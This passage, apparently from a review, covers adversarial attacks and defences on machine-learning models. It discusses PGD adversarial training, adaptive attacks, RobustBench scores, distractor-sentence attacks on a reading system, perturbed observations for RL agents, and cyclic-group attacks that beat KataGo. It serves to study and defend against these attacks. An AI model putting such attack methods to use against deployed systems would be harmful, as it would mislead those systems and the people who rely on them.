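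$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right].$$

The term in braces counts as 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers bound this number from above and below. Running an attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's output on a given input. Counting the correctly labeled images that have certificates gives a lower bound, because some images without one may also be safe.

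Moves in a game have no natural perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues judge Go programs by three other standards. The program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. An attacker should need a lot of computing power to learn to beat it. The program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat adversarial training as a min-max problem:

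$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights $\theta$. The outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of images and use PGD to search for the worst perturbation of each.
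2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then attack the updated network with the next batch.

The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, but Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at that perturbation still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network attacked with PGD, but Madry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell consistently during training.

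*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that they also argued that a network trained against PGD resists a wide range of other attacks. This is plausible for attacks with the same budget, since they all search for high values of the same loss. That reasoning does not cover other kinds of change, such as the altered backgrounds with which Gilmer and colleagues fooled a robust MNIST model.

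### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Some defences make an attack fail without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this kind of problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. An attack can also fail this way on an undefended model. FGSM had no gradient to follow in the DQN agents until Huang and colleagues applied softmax to the Q-values, and a tester who stopped before that step would have called the agents robust.

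A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed or retrained against the particular defence. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which Tramèr, Carlini and others broke 13 recently published defences with stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their detector of altered recordings missed many more attacks once they adapted the attack to it.

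### Scores on the image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each test.

| Test | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
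|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four models and the newest entries in the ranking date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month earlier, instead puts a model by Bartoldson and colleagues, also from 2024, first on CIFAR-10.

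Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes within this budget can make an image's original label wrong, so some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 may not be real mistakes. CIFAR-100 has similar small images but a hundred classes, and even the best model fails on more than half of the images.

Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. Where Bunzel could find figures for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the defended models were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the test. The figures for ordinary networks come from different papers and training methods, so these gaps are approximate.

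### A reading system that learned to skip a sentence

Jia and Liang tried adversarial training on BiDAF, one of the reading systems they had attacked. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training example would have cost too much, so they used AddSent's uncorrected sentences. They trained one copy of BiDAF on the original data plus the resulting adversarial examples and another on the original data alone.

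The modified attack in the last row of the table puts the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph, not at the end as AddSent does. It also uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for questions about people.

| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

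Training recovered about 87% of the points lost to AddSent, but only about 12% of those lost to the modified version, which changed both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers. Jia and Liang conclude that the system had learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and reject the usual fake answers, without learning to check whether a sentence is about the right person or place. Because both changes were made together, the test can't separate the effects of the two shortcuts.

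Madry and colleagues generated new attacks on images as the network changed during training, while Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on a fixed set of adversarial sentences, all generated by one method. Jia and Liang point out that generating new attacks at every training step is practical only when the attack is fast, as gradient attacks on images are.

### Agents with altered observations

Kos and Song took a Pong agent that already played well and continued its training with random noise or an FGSM perturbation in every frame. They then froze the agent and attacked it again. With enough noise or perturbation in training, it resisted FGSM, including perturbations much larger or smaller than those it had trained on. But the map of the actions it chose around a single frame looked even more fragmented than before, so the training had apparently not made the policy smoother. They tested only FGSM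 attacks and warned that slower, more thorough ones might still work.

Stronger attacks defeated agents trained in a similar way. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested DQN agents that had trained with attacks on half of their frames. Under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, the Pong agent lost every point. Even without an attack, it scored 10 instead of 21. The drop was larger for the simulated Hopper robot, which earned 174 without any attack after training with attacks on half of its steps, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. This may be because an agent gathers its own training data, so an attack that makes it play badly also leaves it with little good play to learn from.

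Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty based on their theory of the SA-MDP. They had proved that an attack can do only limited harm if the policy barely changes within the budget. For a DQN agent, the aim is therefore to keep the preferred action's Q-value the highest. They add this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big(Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big),\; -c\right\}.$$

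Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers when it sees the true state $s$, $B(s)$ is the set of observations the attacker may show instead, and $c$ is a small margin.

Suppose a Pong agent's Q-values for "down", "stay" and "up" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the worst allowed perturbation changes them to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The agent would stay put and miss the ball. The penalty is $0.7-0.6=0.1$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the worst perturbation after some training gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, "down" leads by 0.3. With $c=0.1$, the penalty is then at its minimum of −0.1. The formula has the same shape as Carlini and Wagner's attack loss, but training uses it to protect the agent's preferred action.

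The worst observation in $B(s)$ is hard to find, and PGD may miss it. The alternative is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs. The simplest method calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1-x_2$, with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, and each input may change by up to 0.1, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. If the lower bound on the Q-value for "down" is above the upper bound for every other action, "down" is certified for that frame. The true outputs always lie within these bounds, but the bounds are often too wide because they combine extreme values that can't occur together.

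The next table gives average returns without an attack and then under ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Attacks on half of training frames | Penalty, using PGD | Penalty, using bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

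In Pong, the bounds certified every action in the test games, so no attack within the budget could have changed the score. In Road Runner, they certified fewer than half the actions. Zhang and colleagues write that for most tasks nobody can turn certified actions into a guaranteed return, because the environment is too complex. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for this kind of training because the training gives no guarantee for observations the agent has not yet seen.

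Oikarinen and colleagues' method also uses bounds, but it penalises overlap between the ranges of two actions more when the actions differ more in value. It therefore puts little weight on separating equally good actions, such as Pong's two ways of moving up. Both groups trained their agents at a budget of 1/255. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the budget to 5/255, Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent fell from 21 to −19.75, while their own still scored 21. In Road Runner, both agents scored about 44,000 at the smaller budget, but at the larger one Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 3,350 and Oikarinen and colleagues' scored 23,820.

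In their tests, the two ways of measuring robustness gave opposite results for an A3C agent with no special training. The agent scored 21 in Pong under PGD at 1/255, but −21 when they assumed that the attacker could force the worst action the bounds did not rule out at each step. PGD may have missed better attacks, and the bounds may have allowed for attacks that do not exist, so the agent's true robustness is uncertain.

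### Training against an attacker that learns

A smoother network does not help when the policy relies too much on accurate observations, as it did in the small grid with traps. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore alternated between training an attacker to reduce the agent's return and training the agent to withstand the attacks, keeping one fixed while the other learned. They also tried agents with memory, which can use earlier observations when the current one is unreliable.

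The table gives returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six types of attack. The results for each method are from the agent with median robustness among 21 trained with that method.

| Training method | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Penalty from 2020 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Learned attacker | 2,559 → 976 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
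| Learned attacker and memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination worked best on all three robots, which suggests that the penalty and the learned attacker correct different weaknesses. Memory alone did not help much. The score of an Ant with memory but ordinary training still fell to −513.

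The earlier defence was also less effective against the learned attacker. The Ant trained with the penalty scored 3,412 under the strongest attack from 2020 but 2,511 under the learned one. A better attack could likewise lower the scores in the last row of the table, so they are upper bounds.

### Robots that learn to beat one opponent

Gleave and colleagues continued training their runner against the opponent that made it fall over. That opponent's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent preserved more of this ability, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half.

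Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they beat the original runner too. The first attacker never touched the runner, but the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the training protected the runner from being confused by what it saw, and they suggest training against a larger and more varied group of opponents.

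### Three defences for Go

Tseng and colleagues tested defences for Go programs more thoroughly. Go seems a favourable case for a defence, because the programs play far better than people, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and any amateur can learn to avoid the cyclic attack.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from positions like those in the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. The developer added positions from the new attacks, but another retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 search visits per move.

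They also found an attack that does not use a ring of stones. KataGo gives away two stones when the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing, and this revives one of the attacker's dead groups. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new program. The program played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With a moderate amount of search, it usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But a new attacker that also used a ring won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had taken no part in the rounds and was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the program.

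The third defence replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players with enough search. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without further training, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness.

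### What a partial defence is worth

The reading system, the robots and the Go programs all learned to resist the attack they had trained on, but then failed against a new one. In speech, training on attacks also did little to protect Whisper from new recordings that Liao and colleagues generated.

Defences against small perturbations have held up better, probably because a formula defines in advance which perturbations are allowed, so training can search the whole set for the worst one. No formula defines every misleading sentence or every strategy in Go, so training covers only the attacks that some procedure happened to find. Protection against perturbations can still disappear when they exceed the allowed size, as happened with the Pong agent at 5/255.

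One reply is that a defence need not be perfect if it makes attacks take a lot of computing power. The Go results partly support this. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits, and further training did not improve its win rate. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that setting. The attacker that had trained through all nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but it used 26% as much computing power as the program. When the program searched less, the defence did not make attacks harder to train. At 256 visits, the new attacker learned to win most of its games with less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program.

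Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A defender who can collect many attacks, or update the program during an attack, might therefore gain the advantage. The researchers suggest faster ways of finding varied attacks, and training methods that keep using many different opponents.

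The compute needed to find an attack offers less protection when attackers can share what they find. Training the first attacker takes a lot of compute, but a Go expert copied several of the new attacks by hand, including the one on the vision transformer. Once someone publishes such an attack, other people can use it without training anything.
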